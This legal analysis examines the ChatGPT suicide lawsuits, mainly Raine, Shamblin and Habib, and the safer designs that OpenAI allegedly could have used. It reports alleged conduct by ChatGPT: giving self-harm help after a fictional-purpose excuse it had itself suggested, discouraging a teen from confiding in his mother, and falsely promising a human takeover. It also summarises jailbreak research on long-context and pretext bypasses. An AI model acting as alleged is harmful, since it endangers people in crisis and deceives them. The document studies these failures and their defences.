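Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after months of long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) called it the first suit of its kind against the company. The order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) made it one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. There were 33 of these cases by December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

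The suit is a good test case for persistent refusals because the parents say ChatGPT declined to help their son at one point and then helped him.

### What the parents allege

The Raines set out their case most fully in the *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025. Adam started using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, mostly for schoolwork. By late fall he was writing about loneliness and anxiety, and in December he wrote that he found the possibility of suicide calming. His use grew from less than an hour a day in December to nearly four hours a day in March. He told ChatGPT about four suicide attempts between March 22 and April 4.

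The parents allege that ChatGPT answered many of Adam's questions about suicide methods, sometimes adding a crisis line. In one exchange in March, it at first resisted and gave him crisis resources. Adam replied that he was building a character, and ChatGPT then answered the question. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had introduced the fictional reason shortly before, when it offered to help if he was asking for a piece of writing. It had also said it was there for him if he had personal reasons.

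They also allege that ChatGPT advised him against confiding in his mother, discouraged him from leaving a sign that he hoped someone would find, and offered to help write a suicide note. In the last conversation, hours before his death, he sent a photograph of his preparations, and ChatGPT answered technical questions about them.

No court has tested these allegations. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the original complaint used "selective portions of his chats that require more context". It gave the court the transcripts under seal. In December 2025 it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

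### The safer designs in the complaint

In the strict liability count, the parents say that "[s]afer alternatives were both feasible and obvious". They blame OpenAI for its "failure to implement the automatic conversation-termination safeguards" that, they say, it already used to protect copyright. In the negligence count, they say a reasonable company would have built "hard stops" into conversations about suicide or self-harm, checked users' ages and offered parental controls. It would also have "kept the earlier rule that stopped those conversations", or else built in automatic shutdowns and referrals to real help. The complaint also mentions alerts to parents, a form of crisis handoff that is more prominent in *Shamblin v. OpenAI*.

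Under these proposals, OpenAI could have made ChatGPT refuse to discuss suicide at all, made it reliably refuse dangerous help but nothing else, or ended the conversation. Each change would have affected Adam and other users differently.

The "earlier rule" comes from guidelines that OpenAI wrote in 2022 for the people preparing training examples. Under these guidelines, the assistant should refuse inappropriate requests with a line such as "I can't answer that". Inappropriate content included anything that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced the guidelines with its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. On mental health, the Model Spec said the assistant should let users feel heard, point them to crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI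 revised the Model Spec and moved self-harm from the list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

The 2022 rule is worded more narrowly than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the parents describe. A teenager who writes that he feels hopeless is not promoting or depicting self-harm, so OpenAI can argue that the old rule would not have stopped most of Adam's conversations. The newer rules still prohibited the worst of what he allegedly received. The parents acknowledge in their complaint that the February 2025 version said the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm".

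The parents changed their emphasis on this point when they amended their complaint. The original *Complaint* (2025) described the Model Spec as "designed to prevent the very harm that killed Adam Raine". The amended version drops those words and criticizes the Model Spec itself. It calls OpenAI's explanation that safeguards weaken in long conversations a "distraction" from the decision to remove the refusal rule. It also says that ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange.

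The new emphasis makes feasibility easier to prove, since OpenAI had used the old rule for almost two years. But it makes the design's drawbacks harder to defend, because a model that refuses to discuss suicide also turns away people who want to talk about it. The parents also claim that OpenAI should have made its existing ban on enabling self-harm work reliably. Few users would lose anything of value from that change, but the plaintiffs' experts would have to show that engineers knew how to make it by early 2025. The parents are wise to plead both theories.

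### The comparison with copyright

Adam's parents point out in their complaint that ChatGPT refuses to reproduce the full text of a copyrighted book, and that it refused Adam's request for an image of a famous public figure. They infer that OpenAI knew how to block dangerous conversations and chose not to.

This could be powerful evidence of OpenAI's priorities to a jury, but it proves less about feasibility than the parents claim. In both examples ChatGPT declined one request, and in the image example it also invited the user to ask for something else. Neither example shows ChatGPT ending a conversation, or shows whether the refusal would have held after a new excuse or 300 more messages.

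Requests for copyrighted text are also easier to handle than questions about suicide. A request for the full text of a named book is explicit, and software can compare a reply with the original. A question about suicide may come in the same words from someone in danger, a nursing student or a worried parent. Mistakenly cutting off a suicidal person might also hurt them, while harm is unlikely if a chatbot mistakenly refuses to print a book chapter.

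The comparison best rebuts any claim that the model could not refuse at all. OpenAI had working methods for training refusals and for blocking outputs. The dispute is over how well those methods could have worked on this subject in conversations this long.

### 377 flagged messages

OpenAI has a classifier, available to outside developers as its Moderation API, that scores text and images for risks including self-harm. According to the amended complaint, the company's system flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%.

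Suppose that all the flags fell between December 1, 2024 and April 11, 2025, a period of about 19 weeks. A safeguard that used these scores would have triggered this often:

| Threshold | Times triggered | Share of flagged messages | Average per week |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Any flag | 377 | 100% | 20 |
| Above 50% | 181 | 48% | 9.6 |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% | 1.2 |

Even at the strictest threshold, OpenAI would have had 23 opportunities to respond differently. A safeguard that locked Adam's account or sent the conversation to a person the first time would have made the other 22 irrelevant, while one that only displayed a hotline number would have shown it to him about once a week.

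The averages don't show when the flags occurred. The parents say that flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. If the rise was steady, the weekly number would have had to reach about 37 by the end to produce a total of 377 flags. Some weeks may have had many more flags than others, and a safeguard that triggered mostly in the last few days would have had less chance to help. An expert would need the date and score of every message to determine when a safeguard would have triggered.

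It's also unclear who produced the scores, and when. The parents say OpenAI's systems tracked Adam in real time. But they probably had few internal records when they filed the complaint, and someone could have run his saved messages through the Moderation API after his death. If OpenAI had the scores at the time, they are evidence that it had notice of the danger. If not, they still suggest that a usable detector existed, provided the version that produced them was available in early 2025. In September 2024, OpenAI had released a version of the API that could score both text and images.

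The figures don't cover other users. The complaint gives the classifier an accuracy of "up to 99.8%", but accuracy alone is of little use for judging false positives. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that never flagged anyone would therefore be correct for about 99.85% of users.

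If 1,500 of a million users show those signs, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 1,350 people who were at risk and 9,985 who were not. About one flag in eight would be right. If engineers cut the error rate among the others to 0.1%, more than half of the flags would be right. These error rates are hypothetical, and OpenAI is the party that could supply real ones.

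How much false positives matter depends on what the safeguard does. Seven unnecessary hotline links for each useful one may be acceptable, but the same ratio would not be acceptable for calls to the police.

Adam's parents say his last photograph scored 0% for self-harm, despite months of messages that made its meaning obvious. A classifier that judged each message separately would have missed the most dangerous one, so the software would have had to consider the earlier messages to catch it.

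### Why refusals weaken

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a blog post called "Helping people when they need it most". The amended complaint quotes OpenAI's admission that safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions" and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". OpenAI gave the example of a model that correctly suggests a hotline at the first mention of suicide but, after many messages, gives an answer that breaks its rules.

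Safeguards can degrade over a long conversation even though the model itself normally doesn't change. Each time the user sends a message, the same model processes the conversation so far and generates a reply that fits it. After a few messages, little in the conversation counteracts the training that favors refusal. After several hundred, the conversation contains many replies in which the model was warm, agreeable and willing to answer, and a refusal fits that pattern less well. If most of the safety training used short conversations, the model has also had little training in refusing during long ones.

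Researchers had measured a related effect before Adam started using ChatGPT. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil and colleagues filled a model's input with examples of an assistant answering harmful requests. The more examples they included, the more likely the model was to answer a new harmful request. The examples were artificial and far more uniform than a teenager's conversations, but the results showed that a long enough input could get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

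In February 2023, Microsoft temporarily limited conversations with its Bing chatbot to five turns because very long sessions could confuse the OpenAI model it ran on. This makes it hard for OpenAI to argue that nobody could have foreseen trouble in long conversations.

A refusal can also fail in a long conversation because the user has more chances to ask. Suppose a model correctly refuses 99% of dangerous requests and each attempt is independent. The chance that it refuses all of 50 attempts is 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%, so there is a 39% chance of at least one dangerous answer. If the model refuses 99.9% of the time, that chance falls to about 5%. Real attempts aren't independent, since a user learns from each refusal, and this makes a dangerous answer more likely.

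Testing one question at a time does not reveal any of this. The parents rely on the system card for GPT-5, OpenAI's August 2025 report on the model's safety tests. By their account, GPT-4o scored 100% on self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question, but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. They argue that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, the method that made it look safest.

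The gap is large, though some of it may have come from harder questions rather than longer conversations. The score also doesn't show when OpenAI first ran the harder test. A result from before April 2025 would be strong evidence that the company knew of the defect. If OpenAI first ran the test while preparing GPT-5, the plaintiffs would have to argue that it should have tested sooner. That argument seems strong, because a multi-turn test needs no scientific breakthrough.

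### Four ways to make refusals hold

OpenAI could have trained the model on long dialogues. Engineers write or generate conversations in which a user becomes more distressed, changes the stated reason for a question or asks again after a refusal. They reward replies that stay supportive without giving dangerous help. For Adam's question in March, the right training example would have been a conversation in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts and then says that the question is for a story. A model trained on enough of these should learn that the new reason doesn't cancel the earlier disclosures.

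The general technique was available by early 2025, because it uses the same kind of training that already produced refusals. It is unclear how much it would have helped GPT-4o and how long OpenAI would have needed to check for side effects. The technique depends on the model having the earlier disclosures in its context. If Adam made them in another conversation, the software would have had to carry them forward. ChatGPT already had a memory feature, and his parents say it had stored his age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

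A classifier that scores the whole chat history could work even if the model's own refusals failed. It would detect patterns such as repeated disclosures, rising frequency and mentions of a date, and could block a dangerous reply before the user saw it. The complaint alleges that OpenAI could already do this kind of analysis, but doesn't say how accurate it was.

Anthropic had published evidence that classifiers could strengthen refusals with tolerable drawbacks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), published about ten weeks before Adam's death, reported that using classifiers to screen a model's inputs and outputs cut the share of automated attempts that got past the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. The model refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computing power. But the work focused on chemical weapons, and hardly any ordinary users have a reason to ask for details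 about those. Suicide comes up much more often in innocent conversations, so screening for it would probably add more refusals of ordinary requests.

Routing sends a sensitive message to a different model that follows safety rules more reliably. OpenAI adopted this approach in September 2025, saying that its GPT-5 reasoning model applied safety guidelines more consistently (Axios, *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis*, 2025). A reasoning model works through a problem in text before it answers, and this work can include checking its rules.

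OpenAI released GPT-5 four months after Adam died, so it can't itself be the alternative. But OpenAI had released an earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. In OpenAI's own tests, o1-preview responded safely to 93% of difficult harmful prompts, compared with 71% for GPT-4o. OpenAI could have sent flagged messages to it, or to the full o1 model that followed in December. Reasoning models were slow and expensive, and subscribers could send them only a few dozen messages a week, but routing only flagged messages would have kept the cost down. At the average rate in the table, about 20 of Adam's messages a week would have gone to the reasoning model.

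I think routing may be the plaintiffs' most promising technical proposal because OpenAI had the better model and a detector before the harm.

 The published tests used isolated prompts, however, so an expert would still have to show that o1 kept its advantage after hundreds of messages.

Ending the chat is the simplest of the four to build. Once a classifier triggers, the software stops accepting messages and shows the user how to reach help. This cutoff doesn't depend on the model, so the user can't get around it in that conversation by making an excuse or rephrasing. The user can start a new conversation, though, unless the company also restricts the account.

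It is doubtful that ending the conversation would help someone in crisis. In August 2025, Anthropic let some Claude models end persistently abusive conversations, but instructed them not to when a user might be at imminent risk of self-harm. OpenAI can cite that choice as evidence that a careful rival considered ending the chat and rejected it for people like Adam. The plaintiffs can answer that continuing to talk is safer only if the model stops giving dangerous help.

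### Test results since Adam's death

In October 2025, OpenAI, which had worked with more than 170 mental health clinicians, published results for an updated GPT-5 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. Clinicians who compared answers in difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide found 52% fewer undesirable answers from the new model than from GPT-4o. In an automated test of more than 1,000 such conversations, the new model met OpenAI's standard 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5. OpenAI also estimated that its newest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations chosen because they were likely to cause failures.

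The rise from 77% to 91% helps the plaintiffs because it suggests that OpenAI removed more than half of the remaining failures in about two months, once it gave the problem priority. Under *Ault*, they can probably show this improvement to a California jury on their strict liability claim. OpenAI can respond that the improvement built on GPT-5, which did not exist when Adam was alive. OpenAI also wrote the standard and ran the test, and the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which answers were acceptable.

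OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) announced evaluations that "simulate extended mental health-related conversations" but gave no scores. For this case, any later score matters less than a rerun of GPT-4o on the same test, with and without a safeguard that existed in early 2025.

Outside researchers have found that refusals depend on how a person asks. Fortune (2025) described a study in which Ryan McBain of the research organization RAND and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots. The chatbots regularly refused to answer the six questions that clinicians had rated most dangerous, but their responses varied on high-risk questions that were slightly less direct. The researchers asked each question separately, so the results apply to the start of a conversation and don't show whether refusals hold after hundreds of messages.

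The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested a situation closer to Adam's in *Fake Friend* (2025). Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and found that they could often get past a refusal by giving ChatGPT a harmless purpose for the request. They judged 53% of 1,200 responses harmful, across topics that included self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. The tests show that outsiders could easily find the weakness in Adam's exchange, but the 53% figure doesn't estimate how often ordinary teenagers get harmful answers, because the group was looking for failures.

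### What stronger refusals cost other users

In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" for the sake of mental health, and acknowledged that this made it "less useful/enjoyable" for many users without mental health problems. He said the company would relax the restrictions in most cases. The post supports OpenAI's argument that the restrictions burdened other users. But it also helps the plaintiffs, because it shows that OpenAI could impose the restrictions when it chose to, and Altman did not quantify that burden.

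When OpenAI released o1-preview, it reported results on over-refusal, meaning the refusal of harmless requests. It used XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a programmer's question about how to "kill" a process. GPT-4o answered 92.4% of them and o1-preview answered 97.6%. The newer model was also better at refusing harmful prompts, so a safer model does not have to refuse more harmless requests.

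XSTest doesn't cover the people a suicide safeguard would affect most, such as novelists, clinicians and the bereaved. McBain's study included a question in which a person says they are having suicidal thoughts and asks for advice. Refusing to answer that person would be a failure of the safeguard, not an acceptable tradeoff.

Some clinicians support a more restrictive approach. In a September 2025 open letter cited in the amended complaint, they recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thoughts by saying that it is not human and cannot provide the needed support, then referring the user to a trusted person or the 988 crisis line. OpenAI's Model Spec instead reflected the judgment that leaving the conversation could make a distressed person feel dismissed, so a jury may hear credible experts on both sides.

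The narrowest alternative avoids most of this disagreement. The model would continue to discuss the user's feelings and suggest help, but would never supply instructions, help with a plan or discourage the user from telling someone. A novelist could still get an affecting scene, though without working details. Most clinicians who need technical information have professional references. Users would lose much less than they would under a ban on the subject or an abrupt end to the chat.

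This alternative also best fits the California test. Under *Barker*, OpenAI would have to prove that the benefits of its design outweighed the risks, and it is hard to name a benefit of giving those details to a 16-year-old who has disclosed several attempts. OpenAI's better argument is that it was already trying to build this design but could not yet make it reliable.

### Misuse and the terms of use

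OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025, arguing that any harm resulted at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT", as quoted in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. Its terms barred anyone under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent. They also prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards, which OpenAI says Adam did, according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reported that the company also raised Section 230.

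Misuse is a defense in California, but it is hard to establish. Under the state's standard jury instruction, the maker must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that it was not reasonably foreseeable and should count as the sole cause of the harm. A teenager giving a false reason after a refusal is hardly extraordinary. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and the complaint quotes Altman as saying that they use it "as a therapist, a life coach".

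The design claim also depends partly on how easily users can bypass the safeguard. If a child can remove a child-resistant cap by pulling twice, the maker can't defend it by saying the child wasn't supposed to pull. The parents' lawyer, Jay Edelson, responded similarly that Adam had used ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act. The allegation that ChatGPT first suggested the fictional reason further weakens the misuse defense. OpenAI would have a stronger defense against an adult who used a sophisticated technical attack.

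A breach of the terms of use does not settle whether the design was defective. The terms can help show what the company warned against, but they don't make a common use unforeseeable, and California lets minors cancel most contracts. Misuse that does not defeat the claim may still reduce the award. Since *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), California juries have been able to lower damages in strict liability cases by the user's share of the fault. Jurors may be reluctant to assign much fault to a 16-year-old in a suicidal crisis.

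### More than 100 referrals

OpenAI also says that ChatGPT told Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quoted its argument that a full reading of the chats shows his death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to the filing, Adam told the chatbot he had had recurring suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. He also said he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted, as reported in MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025).

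If the plaintiffs argued only that ChatGPT should have displayed a crisis line, the referrals would be strong evidence against them. OpenAI could say that ChatGPT made a hundred referrals without success, more than four times the number of messages that scored above 90%.

The referrals are much weaker evidence against refusal persistence. Each one suggests that the system had detected a sign of danger, and the parents complain that it helped anyway. They say it added crisis resources perfunctorily to detailed answers. A pharmacist who warned a customer about an overdose and then handed over the pills could not rely on the warning alone. The total number of referrals matters less than how often they replaced a dangerous answer rather than accompanying one, which the transcripts should show.

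Adam's history of suicidal thoughts raises the question from *Soule* of whether the same injury would have occurred anyway. His parents' own complaint quotes him as saying he had been suicidal since he was about 11. OpenAI can also argue that he might have found the same information elsewhere if ChatGPT had refused.

The plaintiffs need to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in Adam's death, not the only one. They can argue that a refusal would have delayed him, and that suicidal crises often pass. They can also point out that a search engine would not have discouraged him from confiding in his mother or from leaving a sign for his family, as they allege ChatGPT did. If those allegations are accurate, ChatGPT also made a rescue less likely, and a safeguard against that behavior could have mattered even if Adam had found the information on his own.

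### Suicide as an intervening cause

Courts traditionally treated suicide as an independent act that broke the chain of causation between a defendant's carelessness and the death. California softened that rule in *Tate v. Canonica* (1960). The Court of Appeal explained that a negligent defendant may be liable if the negligence caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide. If the person understood the act and could have resisted, the suicide is an intervening cause and the defendant is not liable. When a defendant had intentionally caused serious mental distress, the conduct needed only to be a substantial factor in the suicide.

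OpenAI can use the negligence rule effectively. Adam's suicidal thoughts began long before he used ChatGPT, and his planning could be evidence that he did not act on an uncontrollable impulse. The plaintiffs could contest that inference, since a person can plan carefully while severely ill, but they would need psychiatric evidence.

A different group of cases helps the parents. In *Meier v. Ross General Hospital* (1968), the California Supreme Court held that people responsible for a patient's care must take reasonable steps to prevent a suicide if they know facts suggesting that it is likely. A suicide doesn't automatically excuse a defendant whose job was to guard against it. The parents can argue by analogy that the whole purpose of the missing safeguard was to prevent suicide, so the suicide can't excuse OpenAI for leaving it out.

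The same court refused to extend that duty to pastors in *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), where parents sued a church whose pastors had counseled their son before his suicide. The court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional, partly because they did not have the control over him that a hospital has over its patients. OpenAI can argue that it had even less control over Adam, who could close the app at any time.

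*Nally* is a greater obstacle to a claim that OpenAI failed to rescue Adam than to a claim that its product helped him die. American law imposes a narrow duty to save someone from a danger you did not create, but a much broader duty not to supply a dangerously designed product. This gives the parents another reason to focus on the answers ChatGPT should have refused to give, and to rely on strict liability as well as negligence. How *Tate*'s rule applies to a strict liability claim over a chatbot is still an open question, and the coordinated cases may give a California court its first chance to answer it.

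## Shamblin v. OpenAI: passing a user in crisis to a human

Refusing a request can keep a chatbot from giving dangerous help, but it leaves the user alone with the chatbot. A crisis handoff tries to bring in a person. Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT told their son a human was taking over when nobody was, which would be worse than leaving this safeguard out.

Zane died by suicide in Texas on July 25, 2025, at age 23, just after finishing a master's degree at Texas A&M University. His parents, Kirk and Alicia Shamblin, sued OpenAI and Altman in a California state court that November, and the suit is now one of the coordinated ChatGPT cases. Tech Justice Law, which represents the parents with two other groups of lawyers, says they are the first plaintiffs to accuse the company of manslaughter.

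### A promise of human help

Lanier Law Firm's *Amended Complaint* (2026) gives the family's account, which no court has tested. Zane began using ChatGPT in October 2023 for computer science coursework. By June 2025 he was telling it about suicidal thoughts. On July 4 one of its replies included the words "i'm letting a human take over from here". When Zane asked whether it could really do that, ChatGPT answered that it could not, and that the message "pops up automatically when stuff gets real heavy". Then it encouraged him to keep talking.

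Zane Shamblin's last conversation with ChatGPT ran from about 11:35 p.m. on July 24 to 4:11 a.m. He wrote from his parked car that he had a loaded gun and a suicide note, and that he planned to die that night. His parents allege that ChatGPT spent most of the next four hours affirming the plan. From 3:54 a.m. he wrote at least eight times that he was about to say goodbye. ChatGPT responded five times by promising him contact with a human. One of those five messages contained the night's only mention of the 988 crisis line. A CNN report carried by the local station KTVZ also put the first hotline number about four and a half hours into the conversation.

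It isn't clear whether OpenAI scripted the message or the model composed it. The parents call it a broken pop-up, which suggests that someone at OpenAI wrote it and set a trigger for it. But their evidence is partly ChatGPT's own explanation, and language models' descriptions of their own software are often false. The model may have generated the promise by imitating the way customer service chats and helplines transfer people. OpenAI's records should show which happened. A script would be easier to classify as design under *Garcia*, because a person would have chosen the words and when they would appear.

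In either case, a chatbot that never promises a transfer it can't make was an available alternative design, and it would have cost OpenAI almost nothing. OpenAI could have deleted the script or added a check that blocked any reply claiming to have contacted someone. A false promise of rescue helps no one, so this change would not have made the chatbot less useful to other users.

Causation is the weak point in the parents' claim about the message. If Zane believed it, he may have waited for help instead of calling someone. But he had asked about the same message three weeks earlier and learned that it was false. OpenAI can argue that he didn't rely on it, and that removing it would not have changed the rest of the night. The parents' better argument is that the message shows the handoff to a human that OpenAI should have built, because someone or something had identified that the conversation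 needed a person.

The promise may also help the parents establish a duty despite *Nally*, where the court held that pastors had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. Under a long-standing rule, a person who takes on a rescue they had no duty to attempt can be liable for doing it carelessly if the victim relied on it or the attempt increased the danger. Telling a suicidal man that a trained human is on the way looks like the start of a rescue. This theory again depends on whether Zane relied on the promise. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) notes that the parents also use the message to support a separate claim that OpenAI deliberately aided a suicide.

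In the count for defective design, the parents name automatic termination of the conversation as the safer alternative, as the Raines did, rather than a working handoff to a human. Elsewhere in the complaint, they object that ChatGPT never notified Zane's family or anyone else. They would be wise to connect termination with notification, because ending the chat at midnight would have left Zane alone in his car.

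### Habib v. OpenAI

Mathias Habib's parents make a similar complaint about a crisis that developed more slowly. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists their suit among four that private plaintiffs filed in San Francisco on October 14, the day eight state attorneys general also sued the company. Mathias was 15 and lived in Rabieh, Lebanon. As Focal News summarizes the allegations, he started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions. Later, after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor. In late March 2026 he began expressing suicidal thoughts and asked whether he should kill himself. His family alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. On April 22 he said he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and ChatGPT allegedly helped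 him.

This case differs from *Raine* in two ways. Tech Justice Law says Mathias had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death. If the evidence supports that, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that he would have died anyway. He also died about six months after OpenAI announced its improved responses to suicidal users, so the family can challenge the safeguards OpenAI built after Adam Raine's death, not just the earlier ones.

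A handoff also has to happen quickly enough to help. Zane's final crisis lasted less than five hours and Mathias's about four weeks, so an alert that took a day to reach a parent would have been too late for Zane that night but early enough for Mathias.

Both families complain that nobody was told. To address this, a chatbot can show a hotline number, connect the user to a live responder, notify a parent or chosen contact, or call the emergency services. These four designs have very different drawbacks.

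### Showing a hotline

When the model or a classifier detects a sign of suicidal thinking, the app displays a crisis line number, and the user must decide whether to call. Google began showing a suicide hotline above some search results in 2010. Character.AI added a hotline pop-up in October 2024, on the day Megan Garcia sued. In August 2025, OpenAI said it had trained ChatGPT to refer Americans to 988, people in Britain to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. California now requires companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

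Referring users to a human is therefore clearly feasible, but some methods are better than others. If the model writes the referral, it can become less likely to do so in a long conversation, as the rest of its safety training also weakens. ChatGPT mentioned a hotline twice in a four-hour conversation with Zane on June 2, according to his parents, and once in the longer conversation on the night he died. If the app displays the referral whenever a classifier detects signs of a crisis, the model's tone can't affect it. In December 2025, Anthropic described such a banner for its Claude chatbot. A classifier scans the conversation, and the banner offers a phone line, a chat with a trained person, or local resources.

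A banner could have appeared as soon as Zane described the gun and the note. But he had already seen the crisis line number on other days and, as far as is publicly known, hadn't called it. Storyboard18 reports that experts interviewed by the *Washington Post* acknowledged that automated prompts and referrals may not be enough for people in severe distress.

### Connecting to a live responder

In this design, when the app detects a crisis, it offers to connect the user with a human counselor. If the user agrees, the app opens a chat or call with a crisis center in the same window, and the chatbot stops replying. With the user's permission, the app can also send the counselor a short summary of the conversation so that the user doesn't have to explain everything again.

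The message promised Zane this handoff to a human. The components for it existed long before 2025. The national lifeline had offered online chat since 2013, and in March 2017 Facebook began letting people talk to crisis organizations through its Messenger app. OpenAI would have needed an agreement with a crisis network and some engineering, but no advance in AI.

In August 2025, within weeks of Zane's death, OpenAI said it was exploring something similar, a network of licensed professionals whom people could reach through ChatGPT. eWeek's *OpenAI Sued By Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* adds that it was considering one-click messages or calls to emergency services, friends or family. Fortune (2025) reported a commitment to make emergency services easier to reach. A button that places a call saves the user from copying a number into a phone, but it is still closer to a hotline link than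 to a live transfer.

The main obstacle is staffing. The health policy group KFF counted about 16.5 million contacts with the 988 lifeline in its first three years, or roughly 106,000 a week. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week, about eleven times the lifeline's average weekly volume. Most of those users live outside the United States and most would probably decline the offer, but even a small share of them would be a large burden on centers that depend on public money and volunteers. A court would have to include the cost of extra counselors in the cost of the design, whether or not OpenAI paid it.

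### Notifying a parent or a chosen contact

OpenAI launched alerts to parents on September 29, 2025, about nine weeks after Zane's death. A parent and a teenager first link their accounts, and either can send the invitation. When software detects possible self-harm in the teenager's chats, a small team of trained reviewers looks at the case. If they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification. It shares only what it thinks they need for the teenager's safety, not the full conversation. An OpenAI official told *Wired* at the launch that an alert should arrive within hours.

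Adults got a version called Trusted Contact on May 7, 2026, when OpenAI published *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). As Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Trusted Contact for adults*, explains, it extended a system that had covered only linked teen accounts. It works in five steps:

1. The user nominates one adult in the settings, and that person has a week to accept.
2. If the software later detects a serious possibility of self-harm, ChatGPT warns the user that OpenAI may notify the contact.
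3. ChatGPT encourages the user to reach out first and suggests ways to start the conversation.
4. A "small team of specially trained people" reviews the case.
5. If the reviewers find a serious risk, OpenAI alerts the contact by email, text or a notification in the app.

These steps come mostly from Engadget's *ChatGPT can reach out to a friend if you're at risk*. According to Health Tech World's *ChatGPT adds mental health safety feature*, the alert gives only the general reason, without chat details or transcripts, and asks the contact to check in, and either the user or the contact can end the arrangement.

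OpenAI's competitors have taken similar steps. In February 2026, Meta announced alerts for parents whose teenagers repeatedly search Instagram for suicide or self-harm terms, and said it was developing similar alerts for conversations with its AI. Character.AI has emailed parents weekly since March 2025, but the emails report time spent and favorite characters, not signs of a crisis.

The nine-week gap gives Zane's parents good evidence of feasibility. Invitations, text messages and human reviewers were ordinary technology in July 2025, and OpenAI already had a classifier. Under *Ault*, the parents can probably show the jury both launches on their strict liability claim. OpenAI can reply that it also had to set thresholds, train reviewers and decide what to disclose, and that a launch nine weeks after a death doesn't mean the work took nine weeks.

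The complaint says Zane's phone shared its location with his parents, which is unusually helpful for showing causation. In June, when he had stopped answering anyone and his phone had not moved for days, they used the location to send the police to his apartment. If someone had alerted them soon after he described the gun, they might have had hours to find his car and send help. An alert triggered by his first goodbye, at 3:54 a.m., would have left them 17 minutes.

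Trusted Contact works only for people who turn it on. Zane had silenced his parents' calls and might never have named them. But he had used ChatGPT since 2023, well before the worst of his depression, and shared an apartment with a close friend from high school. If OpenAI had asked every new user to name a contact at signup, he might have done so. An alert that the app asks everyone to set up is therefore a stronger alternative design than one users have to find in the settings.

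The Habibs face a similar problem. Parental alerts had existed for six months when Mathias first wrote about suicide, so OpenAI can say that it had already built the safer design. Published accounts don't say whether his family had linked accounts. His father told reporters that they had no worries about the technology, and parents with no worries seldom set up monitoring. As with the driving code that Mallory Harcourt had never heard of, the dispute would be about the default. OpenAI could have required a linked parent for any account that appeared to belong to a minor, but that would have excluded teenagers whose parents refused or were the source of danger.

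### Calling the emergency services

The most forceful design can send local responders to a user without the user's consent or knowledge. Software flags a conversation, a reviewer confirms that the danger is imminent, and the company gives the responders the user's name and location.

Facebook has referred users in crisis to human reviewers since 2017. Its software looked for posts and live videos suggesting suicidal intent, and trained staff decided whether to contact local authorities. Mark Zuckerberg wrote in November 2018 that the system had helped responders reach about 3,500 people in a year. That makes it hard to call the design impossible for a company of OpenAI's size.

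OpenAI rejected this safeguard for adults. In August 2025 it said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. It treats threats to other people differently, but human review of those cases does not guarantee safety. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman alleges that reviewers restored a flagged account that later pushed her stalker's delusions. Altman wrote in September 2025 that, for minors, OpenAI would try to reach the parents and, if it could not, would contact the authorities in cases of imminent harm.

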